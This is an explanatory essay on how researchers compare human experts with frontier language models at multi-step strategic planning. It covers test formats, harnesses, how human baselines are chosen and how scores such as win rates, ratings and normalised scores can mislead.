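# Human Experts and Frontier Language Models on Multi-Step Strategic Planning: How the Comparisons Are Built and What Gaps They Show

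## What is compared when strategists and language models plan?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text how to continue a piece of writing. People now also ask them for plans, and researchers have begun to test these plans against human ones by giving a model and a group of people the same long problem and comparing their scores. The people may be competitive wargamers (who fight simulated battles under fixed rules), military planners, MBA students or strong board-game players. The models are usually frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. The human score is called the human baseline. If researchers group the participants by skill, each group is called a stratum, and a model can beat one stratum while trailing another.

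The choice of test may matter outside research too. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the opening essay of a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, argues that AI will enter strategy where people can best measure its performance, not where the reasoning is deepest.

Most definitions of strategy, according to the same essay, share a core: people select actions to bring about a future they want. This is broad enough to include everyday tasks such as planning a dinner. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, narrow it by listing what makes strategic decisions hard. The decisions depend on one another, the stakes are high, and the planner commits resources over several periods and cannot fully undo those commitments. Feedback is late and noisy, and there is no clear precedent. Strategic planning means making a series of linked and partly irreversible decisions under uncertainty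 and with delayed feedback, often against an opponent who is also planning. The number of linked decisions between the start of a plan and its outcome is the horizon, which varies widely. The business simulation that Allen and McDonald used, about a battery company, has eight yearly rounds, while a match of the video game StarCraft II involves thousands of decisions.

One-shot advice lacks most features of multi-step strategic planning. A model that writes a memo on whether to enter a market makes one recommendation and never deals with the results. Much of the earlier evidence on AI and strategy came from roughly similar tasks, such as rating start-up ideas. Puzzles such as sudoku may take many steps, but all the information is on the page, nothing moves in response, and the solver can erase a wrong entry. Chess is a borderline case. Both players see the whole board, so the only uncertainty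 is what the opponent will do, but moves are final and a bad one may take twenty turns to show.

### One problem, set three ways

In an invented example, a commander must take a town. The attack needs six loads of supplies at the front, and a damaged road carries one load a day. The commander can instead spend the first two days repairing a bridge, during which no supplies move, and then send three loads a day. Enemy reinforcements are equally likely to reach the town on the morning of day six, seven or eight. An attack succeeds only if it happens before they arrive. The defender may also raid the repaired bridge once and close it for a day.

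Hauling from the start allows an attack on day seven, by which time the reinforcements have arrived in two cases out of three. Repairing first allows an attack on day five, which is always before they arrive. If the defender raids the bridge, the attack slips to day six and fails in one case out of three. So repairing first is better whatever the defender does. But at the end of day two, the commander who hauled has two loads at the front and the commander who repaired has none, so judging by progress at that point would favor the worse plan.

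A researcher can turn this into **position questions** by stopping the game at the end of day two and asking what the commander should do next or what the defender is likely to try. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from replays of real wargame matches in this way. Everyone faces the same position, which makes answers easy to compare, and separate questions can show whether someone misread the map or misjudged the opponent. But the answers don't show whether the planner would have reached that position. A planner who would have hauled supplies from day one, rather than repairing the bridge, can still get full marks for sending supplies over the repaired bridge.

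**Whole episodes** are complete runs of a game or simulation, from first decision to final result, so the player has to live with every early mistake. One result proves little, however, because luck affects it. Suppose one commander hauls, another repairs and suffers a raid, and each plays a separate episode. In one pairing out of nine, the hauler wins and the repairer loses purely because of luck. This never happens if both face the same arrival day. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to poker. It describes a platform on which language models play one another at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of poker, and the platform dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the two players swapping seats and cards the second time. Some luck remains because the players' choices diverge as the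 session goes on.

Episodes can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with planning. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 short text games whose rules and goals the player must discover by experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them, but it won 69 when given each game's rules in plain language, with no hints on tactics. Most of its difficulty lay in finding out the rules, so the first score alone could easily be mistaken for a measure of its planning.

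The commander could also hand in **a written plan** before day one. Markers then score it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the plan repairs the bridge first, shows the arithmetic for the loads and allows for a raid. *MA-Bench* (2026) applies this method to military staff work, with rubrics written by experts and a language model as the marker. A written plan shows what the planner expected and why. The result of an episode doesn't show this, because a commander who repaired the bridge on a whim wins just as often as one who did the sums. But nobody carries out the written plan, so its writer may get the mark for mentioning a raid without knowing what to do when the bridge closes on day four. A good idea that the rubric's writers missed may also get no marks.

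I would therefore not expect a planner's rank to carry over cleanly from one form to another.

A model can rank high in one game and low in another, even when both games are played in the same form. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' results for leading models as of February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and eighth out of ten at poker, while GPT-5.2 came fourth at chess and first at poker.

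### How a language model takes a turn

A person plays at a board or a screen, but a language model takes in text (and often images) and produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to connect it to the game. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness as a system outside the model that aims to give it exactly the context it needs at every step, and includes tools and memory among its parts.

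The simplest kind of harness is a loop. The basic harness of Battleday and colleagues adds the current state of the game to the conversation, takes one legal action from the model, applies it, and repeats until the game ends. In the supply problem, the model would receive a short description of the state (day three, bridge open, no supplies at the front) with a list of available actions, and would reply with one of them.

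Small choices in this loop affect what a score means. In the chess games of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the model gets the position in a standard one-line notation and a record of the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, the only feedback is that the move was invalid. After four failed attempts in a row, it loses the game. A loss can come from a poor plan or from an error about where the pieces are, and the researchers count retries separately to help distinguish the two.

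The harness also provides the model's memory, since a model generally carries nothing from one turn to the next except what the harness sends back to it. In the poker games, the harness sent back the full text of all earlier hands in a 100-hand episode. Longer games can exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and in 6.1% of the runs by Battleday and colleagues the harness had to drop the oldest steps. The usual remedy is to keep notes. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares a basic harness with one that keeps a scratchpad of plans and lessons and a database of landmarks. The second harness also supplies strategic advice, so either the advice or the notes could explain a difference between the two.

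The harness can greatly affect a score, so it is risky to credit the score to the model alone. *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model. In *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), memory support helped most in games where early moves have delayed effects. But adding more software does not always help. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts, one harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 44% to 100% on one task and lowered it from 58% to 42% on another. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 did no better at their hardest games inside full agent products than in the plain loop.

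Elicitation is the broader effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, notes or practice. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consulted professional poker players on their prompt, which tells the model to maximise its expected winnings. Without that instruction, they point out, a model could reasonably play to protect its bankroll or to entertain. The supply problem leaves the goal similarly unclear, since a commander ordered only to "manage the front" might sensibly never attack.

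Contamination can instead raise a score. If the test or solutions to it were in the model's training data, the model may be reproducing an answer instead of planning. Allen and McDonald renamed the company, products and markets in their simulation for this reason. When they asked six models about the simulation under its real name, four described it in detail, but under the new name none could give relevant advice. The scenario texts in *MA-Bench* have never been on the public internet, which rules out word-for-word recall, but the military doctrine behind them may still have been in the training data.

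### What the game-playing champions leave open

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and computers have since overtaken people at Go and reached the top ranks of StarCraft II. Those systems were very different from language models, so their results do not settle how well language models plan.

Deep Blue and the later chess program Stockfish searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them by features that human experts had chosen. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero replaced those features with a neural network. AlphaZero started from random play with only the rules, and the network learned to judge positions from games against itself. Training took 44 million games for chess, 24 million for shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million for Go. DeepMind trained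 a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

StarCraft II is closer to the supply problem, because players see only part of the map and must balance their economy against the fighting. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that their system, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. It first learned from replays of human games, then played for 44 days in a league of rival programs. DeepMind said each agent in an earlier version had up to 200 years of playing experience, according to the technology site bit-tech.

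Building an AlphaZero for the supply problem would require writing the problem's rules as a program and having the system play it an enormous number of times. The resulting system could handle only that problem. A language model starts planning after reading a paragraph of rules. Its training data may well include chess games and books on logistics, but it has usually had no practice at the specific task.

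In chess, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 as of April 2026 and reports no known language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. It names OpenAI's o3 as the best model of this kind. That ranking was already out of date, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview stood more than 300 points above o3 on the scale of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues.

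Practice also complicates the comparison with people. An elite wargamer has spent years on the game, while the model has at most read about it, so a loss to that player may reflect lack of practice as much as weak planning. Researchers can reduce this difference by letting the model practise or by choosing people who are also new to the task, as Allen and McDonald did by counting only each student's first full run.

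## Who counts as an expert?

A claim that a model plans "worse than experts" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the experts. They usually choose by title, years of practice, competitive rank or a qualifying test, and these methods can select quite different people. Much of the evidence on this comes from outside strategic planning, but planning studies face the same choices.

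Credentials are the easiest qualification to check. *SciPredict* (2026), which asked people and models to predict the results of scientific experiments, used a human baseline in which 74.4% of participants had doctorates, and matched the questions to each person's field. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark, accepted a PhD or equivalent industry experience, set minimum years of laboratory and programming work, and checked résumés. The 249 MBA students in Allen and McDonald's business simulation are also defined by a credential, though they were still earning it. Other studies emphasise years of practice. The consultants, bankers and lawyers who built the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026) had 12.9 years of experience on average.

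Competitive rank is different because it comes from results against other players. It suits chess, video games and wargaming, the setting of Yin and colleagues' benchmark. It can also show how much the choice of skill level matters. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 2018 OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 beat a semi-professional team in the 99th percentile of skill, then lost to professionals. The program beat the world champions in April 2019.

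A rank covers only one game, however, so a researcher who invents a new game to avoid contamination will find no ranked players. The researcher can use a qualifying test instead. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes the tests used for SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark of language understanding. For one task, people had to label at least 65% of 20 practice examples correctly. For six others, they had to do at least as well as the median worker in training, so the "human" score came from roughly the better half of the applicants.

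### Credentials and measured skill

Experts' ratings of one another were a poor guide to who answered accurately in *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), which tested the common assumption that a senior title or a long career goes with better judgment. The study included 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. At six workshops, participants briefly introduced themselves and then rated how well each person would do on factual questions about the field. More experienced people generally got higher ratings, but the correlations between ratings and accuracy were never stronger than 0.47, and none was statistically significant.

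Status may still predict accuracy to some degree. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and five to ten questions, too few to detect a modest link. In four of the six workshops, the more highly regarded people were somewhat more accurate even before any discussion.

Experience seems to improve judgment where feedback is quick and clear, as Burgman and colleagues note about weather forecasting. Strategists get late and noisy feedback, so years of practice may be an especially weak guide to their skill.

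Years of experience may also fail to predict who performs better within a skilled group. In *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*, fingerprint examiners remembered prints much better than novices did, but among the 30 examiners, accuracy was not significantly related to years of experience. Skill can also be narrower than a job title suggests. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* notes that expertise in one area of radiology does not necessarily apply to the others. Likewise, a colonel who has spent a career in logistics may be a novice at a wargame about air defence.

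A rough calculation shows that choosing experts by credentials instead of skill could reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose that skill at a planning game follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.3 with credentials. Skill can be measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread around their mean. The top tenth of people by credentials would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in skill, while the top tenth by skill would average about 1.75. A model one standard deviation above the mean would beat the typical credentialed expert and lose to the typical expert chosen for skill.

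Credentials are still the right way to choose experts for some questions. A company deciding whether to let a model draft its plans wants to compare the model with the managers who write them now, however skilled they are. A claim about the best people can do requires participants with proven results. For general human ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

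### What studies leave out

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Wei, Paskov and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML, draws on research about measurement and AI evaluation to provide a framework and checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. The researchers applied the checklist to 115 baseline studies and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. An earlier workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, covered 113 baselines. Researchers can also use the checklist to plan their own baselines.

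Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the papers.

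Their own experiment shows why a missing time limit matters. They showed people an image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and gave the question either before or after it. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% after a glimpse to 81.0% for people who saw the question first and had unlimited time. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people in the easiest condition. Planning is a very different task, but time probably matters there too. In the supply problem, a commander with one minute to decide might start hauling because there was no time to work out that repairing the bridge is the better choice.

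*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but its section on human baselines would suit planning studies as well. Researchers who follow it report who the participants were, how they recruited them, what the participants scored, how the human test differed from the model's, and what they did to bring out the participants' best performance. Declerck and colleagues would also have researchers report each person's answers, so that others can recompute the human score in a different way.

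### The best player or the average one

Recomputing the score can change the result a great deal. Suppose that ten people each play a planning game once, and that their scores come from a bell curve with a mean of 100 points and a standard deviation of 20. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the second best about 1.0 above it. A model that scores 100 has done exactly as well as the average person, but it can appear to be far behind:

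| Human score used as the baseline | Expected value | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all players | 100 | 0 |
| Better of two players | 111 | 11 |
| Second best of ten | 120 | 20 |
| Best of ten | 131 | 31 |
| Best of twenty | 137 | 37 |

Recruiting more people widens the gap to the best player even though nobody plays better. Luck also inflates the top score. If half of the variance in scores comes from luck, the top scorer among the ten would average only about 115 on a second attempt.

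Some benchmarks use top scores. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing research experiments, at least two experts attempt each task and the best attempt becomes the expert baseline. Different experts may do best on different tasks, so there may be no single expert who could match this baseline across all of them. The "100%" human score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, is even further from any one person's result, because it means that at least two people solved at least part of each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, says its writer knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

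Majority votes can also raise the human score. If five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, and one used a plain average. A vote could reasonably stand in for a planning staff, but it overstates what one planner can do.

In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people play for the first time and without instructions, from the second-best person on each level to the median. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one player's lucky early choice could set the old baseline. This change and another to the scoring together raised scores by only half a percentage point. Leading models had scored below 1% that March, so they were far behind people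 by either baseline.

The choice of human baseline matters more once a model is close to human level. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The share would presumably be lower against the second-best person. Even the median comes from a somewhat selective group, because *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) ranks only the people who completed the level.

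The same bias favours machines when researchers compare the best of several models with the average person. If ten models' scores came from the same bell curve as people's, the top model would on average beat the human mean by 31 points, even though models as a group were no better. Trying one model in several harnesses and reporting the highest score has a similar effect. Researchers can remove the effect of luck by choosing the best model on one set of episodes and reporting its score on another. But if the models differ in skill, a fair comparison would match the winner with the best human player, chosen in the same way.

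Published studies often test a model that is well behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the strongest public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of AI capability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, the median gap was 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. If elite strategists beat a model that was well behind the frontier, the result would be weak evidence about how they compare with frontier models.

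### Matching the conditions

Even well-chosen experts may face a different task from the model, for example because of time limits. *ABC-Bench* gave its experts up to five hours per task, and *TasteVal* gave people and models the same time and computing budgets. But a model may draft dozens of plans in the time a person takes to read the rules, so equal time does not mean equal effort, and the model's running time and cost are worth reporting too.

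Practice is harder to match between humans and models, because nobody can say how many hours of play a model's training data equals. *TasteVal* tried to strengthen its human baseline by paying experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they saw the task. *SciPredict* had people answer every question twice, first unaided and then with background notes, because the models had been tested the same way.

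Rules about tools can be quite specific. The experts in *TasteVal* had the same AI coding assistant as the models but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which were the skills under test. *ABC-Bench* banned AI help and enforced the ban by taking screenshots and comparing people's answers with those of models. Even without outside tools, a program may have built-in help that people lack. Canaan and colleagues compare a chess program's search through future positions to letting a human player try out moves on spare boards, which tournaments forbid.

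People also need a reason to try. Pay on SuperGLUE tasks ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the poor human scores. In *M3-BENCH* (2026), 50 crowd workers were paid by the hour to play games that mix cooperation and competition, and the paper lists the lack of a performance bonus as a possible limitation. But bonuses can also lead people to put less effort into hard tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* paid $5 for each game solved, and a few players gave up on hard games to rush through easier ones. The researchers sensibly excluded those sessions, but dropping careless players raises the human score, so researchers should report whether they also dropped any of the model's bad runs.

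Experts and models need the same instructions, including what counts as winning. Identical wording may not be enough, because a map a person takes in at a glance may reach the model as a long list of coordinates. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that such incidental demands can hide what a model can do. They also affect people. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when Kang and colleagues used the original two to five answer options instead of two.

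The number of attempts can greatly change a result. A planner who wins 30% of episodes has a 97% chance of winning at least one in ten, so comparing one side's best of ten attempts with the other side's single attempt would be badly misleading. *ABC-Bench* ran each model ten times per task and reported the average. The two sides should also attempt the same tasks. On one part of SuperGLUE, people answered only 3% of the questions that the systems did.

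### Equal terms or natural terms

If people and models have the same information, tools and time, a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the planning itself. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving both groups the same or closely similar trials, and designing the test so that fatigue or poor memory does not lower human scores unless the study is about those.

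When a program and its human opponents play under different conditions, the results might be misleading. An early version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, could see the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from any player, and it beat two professionals in private matches. DeepMind then made it move its view around the map as a person does, and it lost a live match to one of them. One match isn't enough to establish that the wider view made the difference, but the loss makes the earlier wins harder to interpret.

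The two sides cannot be matched completely, however. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a contest can be unfair: what each side perceives, how it acts, its experience, its knowledge of the game, its computing power, its emotions and its common sense. They argue that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could be equal on all seven. Some matching would also be pointless. Requiring a Go program to place its stones with a robot arm, for example, would not make the match a better test of skill at Go.

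Matching conditions can also remove abilities that matter in practice. A model's speed, which may be an unfair advantage in a game, may be very useful in a military headquarters. Military planners usually have colleagues, maps and manuals, so an officer typing alone into a text box may do much worse than usual. If a study is meant to help decide whether people or models should write plans, it should let each side work as it normally would and report the resources each plan required.

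A study can compare experts and models both with and without added resources. In the supply problem, the commander and the model could first get the same paragraph of rules, no tools and one attempt. In a second round, the commander could have a staff and a day to plan, while the model could use its notes and run code. If the model trailed in the first round and led in the second, the added resources would be the likely reason, and a researcher could then remove them one at a time to see which mattered.

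## How is a long plan scored?

A long plan may contain hundreds of decisions, but most comparisons reduce it to one number. Researchers can count wins, add up results over an episode, estimate each player's chance of winning during play, rate players by their matches against one another, or mark a written plan against a rubric. Changing the scoring method can reverse the ranking of two players, even if neither plays differently.

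### Wins and losses

A win is the easiest score to interpret, though a lucky win counts as much as a decisive one. But each episode, however long, yields only one yes or no. Suppose the defender in the supply problem always raids the repaired bridge. The commander who repairs first then wins two times out of three, and the commander who hauls wins one time out of three. Even with a gap this large, a researcher would need more than 30 episodes of each plan for an 80% chance of detecting it. If one player won 60% of the time and the other won half the time, detecting the difference would take nearly 400 episodes each.

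Few researchers can afford that many long games. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families of related models on Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns, against the game's built-in opponents. The models won 3 of 23 games, a sample far too small to show whether any family was better than another. Each game took two to eight hours and cost about $31 to $229 in fees, so 400 games would cost roughly $12,000 to $92,000 per model.

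### Totals over an episode

Researchers can get more information from each episode by adding up what the player achieves along the way, such as money, territory or points. This total rewards steady progress and is usually less noisy than a single win or loss, but someone has to decide how much each achievement counts.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FM-Bench*, put language models in charge of an invented football club for 20 simulated years. The model trades players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and picks teams, and it makes these decisions at roughly 340 to 400 stops. Fixed scripts run the 15 rival clubs, five at each of three skill levels. Each stop opens a fresh conversation, so the model can pass its intentions on only through a notebook. For a club that gains value and lasts all 20 years, the score is:

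Score = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

H is the club's honours points, with 100 for a league title and 20 for a top-four finish. V is the gain in the club's net worth after inflation, and M is the value of its squad, both averaged over the last three seasons. Because of the logarithms, each further success adds less to the score. From title points alone, one title adds 17.7 and ten titles add 51.7, about three times as much. A club that goes bankrupt or fires its manager can restart up to three times, with a penalty. A run that ends permanently at the halfway point keeps at most 28% of a positive score.

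These weights are judgment calls. Wang and colleagues tuned them on scripted players before running any models. They required scores to rise from random play to doing nothing, then to a careful script, and finally to an "oracle" script that can read hidden facts such as footballers' true ability.

In the results, published in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score of the 15 models, at 90.94. The oracle averaged 95.54, the careful script 17.05, doing nothing −0.90 and random play −17.21. Of six people who had never played the game before, two completed the 20 years, scoring 74.64 and 59.95. The other four permanently lost their jobs and scored between −3.78 and 5.39.

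Each model played in three versions of the football world, and for some models the 20-year total varied widely between them. The standard deviation was 0.15 for Kimi K2.6 and 22.73 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2 had almost identical averages, 83.19 and 83.17, but GLM-5.2 was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.92 compared with 12.03 for Muse Spark 1.1.

Totals taken partway through can also be misleading. In one version of the world, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five years and again after ten, then finished twelfth. The five-year ranking correlated at only 0.19 with the final one. A two-day total would be misleading in the supply problem too, because the commander who repairs the bridge has nothing at the front by then.

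### The chance of winning during play

One way around this problem is to learn from finished games which positions tend to lead to victory. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for Civilization V in a separate benchmark, also named *CivBench*. Eight players compete in each game. The language model chooses which kind of victory to pursue, which technologies to research and how much weight to give aims such as expansion or defence. The game's built-in AI moves the units, so the model's score depends mainly on its strategy rather than its tactics.

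The predictor is a small neural network. For each turn, it takes in 23 measures of every player's position, such as cities, technologies and military strength, along with how far the game has progressed. It gives each of the eight players a probability of winning, and these add up to one. It is trained to give a higher probability to the player who went on to win. The researchers had 551 games: 307 with language models, 194 in which the built-in AI played itself, and 50 with a deliberately weakened player. They always tested the network on games it had not trained on, because neighbouring turns are nearly identical and splitting a single game's turns between training and testing would have made the test too easy.

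They checked the predictor in three ways:

- **Does it predict winners?** Given one position of an eventual winner and one of an eventual loser, the network gave the winner a higher chance 86.5% of the time. The game's own running score managed 82.5%, and it did poorly on victories other than conquest.
- **Does it use sensible signals?** In a simpler predictor built from the same measures, falling behind in technology counted heavily against a player. Military measures mattered surprisingly little in the network, even for conquest, perhaps because a single turn does not show whether a campaign is gaining momentum.
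- **Do other predictors agree?** The researchers built seven predictors and derived a ranking of players from each. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.925. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because predictors trained on the same games can share the same mistakes.

The predictor gives higher scores to positions that resemble those of past winners, so an original plan could score low until it succeeds. In 146 of the 551 games, the winner did not have the strongest estimates over the whole game, and the researchers adjusted the standings to put the winner first. But the predictor transferred fairly well between different kinds of player. When the researchers separated games with language models from games without them, its success rate fell only from 86.5% to 84.4%.

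### Ratings

Chen and colleagues then converted the standings within each game into ratings, which place all players on one scale according to whom they outperform. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above another is expected to finish ahead 64% of the time. A rating measures success against a particular pool of opponents, so it can change when the pool does, and it doesn't measure human performance unless people are in the pool.

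The built-in AI's strategy had a rating of 1500. The best language model setup, with Kimi K2.5, reached 1503, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 1497. Neither differed significantly from the built-in AI, and no model was consistently better than it. The weakened player, with neutral settings and random choices of technology and policy, got 1339. So the models made much better strategic choices than the weakened player, and the best setups roughly matched the built-in AI, whose rules volunteers had refined for more than a decade. These results date from April 2026, and all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 were open-weight, so anyone can download them. The results provide little evidence about the strongest models at the end of 2026.

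The harness also affected ratings. In some games, a weaker model summarised the state of play before each turn, which raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99.

Estimates from every turn reduce the number of games needed, but some ratings still took about 20 games to settle and others took 50 to 60. One Qwen 3.5 setup was rated 1550 early on, then fell to around 1425. A researcher who stopped early would have reported that it beat the built-in AI.

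### Putting scores on a human scale

None of these numbers shows by itself how close a model is to a person. Researchers often rescale them with this formula:

Normalised score = (model − floor) / (human − floor)

A score of 0 means the model matched the floor, which is usually random play. A score of 1 means it reached the human level, and a negative score means it did worse than the floor.

The formula became common in research on Atari video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) shows that dividing each score by that of random play can distort results. In the game Freeway, random play scores close to 0, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turn into thousands. Adding a human score gives the scale a second fixed point, but the result then depends on which human the researchers choose. *GDI* (2021) argues that the usual Atari baseline is far below the best human players, so calling a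 program "superhuman" for beating it is misleading. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses the human world record instead.

Averages of normalised scores can also hide poor results. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores, including human scores of 30.5 in Breakout and 69,571 in Private Eye. By these references, a program that scored 400 in Breakout and 10,000 in Private Eye would be at 1,383% and 14% of the human level. Its average would be almost 700%, even though it was far worse than the human at Private Eye. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reduces this problem by leaving the highest and lowest quarters of the scores out of its average.

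The unit of measurement can matter as much as the choice of human. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives figures for Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Random play takes 3.5 fatigue per round, an expert takes about 0.6, and in July 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The two models had therefore covered 48% of the distance from random play to the expert:

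(2.1 − 3.5) / (0.6 − 3.5) = 0.48

The same play looks much worse when measured in rounds per day. Random play lasts about 5.3 rounds, the models about 7.7 and the expert about 15:

(7.7 − 5.3) / (15 − 5.3) = 0.25

The figures differ because the same reduction in fatigue adds more rounds when fatigue is already low. The numbers fit a simple rule in which the 24-card deck shrinks each round by one card plus the fatigue, so a day lasts about 24 / (1 + fatigue) rounds. Going from 3.5 fatigue to 2.5 adds only 1.5 rounds, while going from 1.6 to 0.6 adds almost six. Both percentages are correct. Fatigue per round measures how well a player avoids damage, while rounds per day are closer to what the game rewards, because a player needs time to complete objectives. The human level is uncertain because it is based on one experienced player's recollections. If the expert really took 0.8 fatigue per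 round, the percentages would be 52% and 30%.

The football results from Wang and colleagues show how much the floor and the human level can matter together. Claude Fable 5's 90.94 becomes:

| Floor | Human level: best of the six people (74.64) | Human level: mean of the six people (23.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play (−17.21) | 1.18 | 2.68 |
| Doing nothing (−0.90) | 1.22 | 3.81 |
| Careful script (17.05) | 1.28 | 12.05 |

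The choice of floor makes little difference when the best person's score is used as the human level. The mean human score was only slightly above the careful script's, so with that script as the floor, the formula divides by a small number and gives a very large result. The median human score was below the script's, so using the median with the same floor would give the model a negative score even though it beat all six people. Readers need the raw scores as well as the normalised one to notice these problems.

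### When a script stands in for people

Many studies have no human players and use a script or another model as the opponent and the point of comparison. Scripts are much faster than people. Wang and colleagues' scripts can run through 20 simulated years in 76 seconds, while their human players took between an hour and a half and ten hours. Scripts also play the same way against every model, which makes the models' scores easier to compare.

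But comparing a model with a script shows only how well the model does against that script. Chen and colleagues found that the best models roughly matched the built-in AI at strategy, but not whether a good human player would beat both. The score of Wang and colleagues' careful script would have been a poor estimate of human performance, because two of the six people scored far above it and the other four well below it.

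A fixed opponent also cannot fully adapt, so a model may succeed with a plan that an adaptive rival would soon counter. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting all 15 models and the careful script in one league. Every model scored lower than it had against scripts. Kimi K2.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 74.59 points to 0.21. Ten different models won the shared league's title, whereas in the four best runs against scripts, one club eventually won it every year. The shared league was run only once, so the exact places are uncertain, but one would expect scores to fall generally when rivals can outbid the leader for its best players.

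Human opponents might expose weaknesses that model opponents don't, such as a habit people learn to exploit. A league of models can't rule this out, because the models may all fail to notice the same weaknesses.

### Rubrics and model judges

A written plan has no outcome to measure, so graders score it against a rubric, giving credit for what the rubric's writers thought to include. Luck during play does not affect the score, but different graders can score the same plan differently.

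Graders can also write a human standard into a rubric without measuring how people perform. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects, using the standard they expect of employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Full marks here represent what an employer hopes for, and real employees might sometimes fall short too.

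Expert markers are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model, called a model judge, do the marking. The judge receives the task, the plan and either one criterion or the whole list. It decides whether the plan meets each criterion, and a program adds up the marks. Researchers can also ask the judge for an overall score or have it choose the better of two plans. Model judges are cheap and can apply the same criteria to thousands of plans. In Soumik (2026), *Judging the Judges*, the most accurate setup cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

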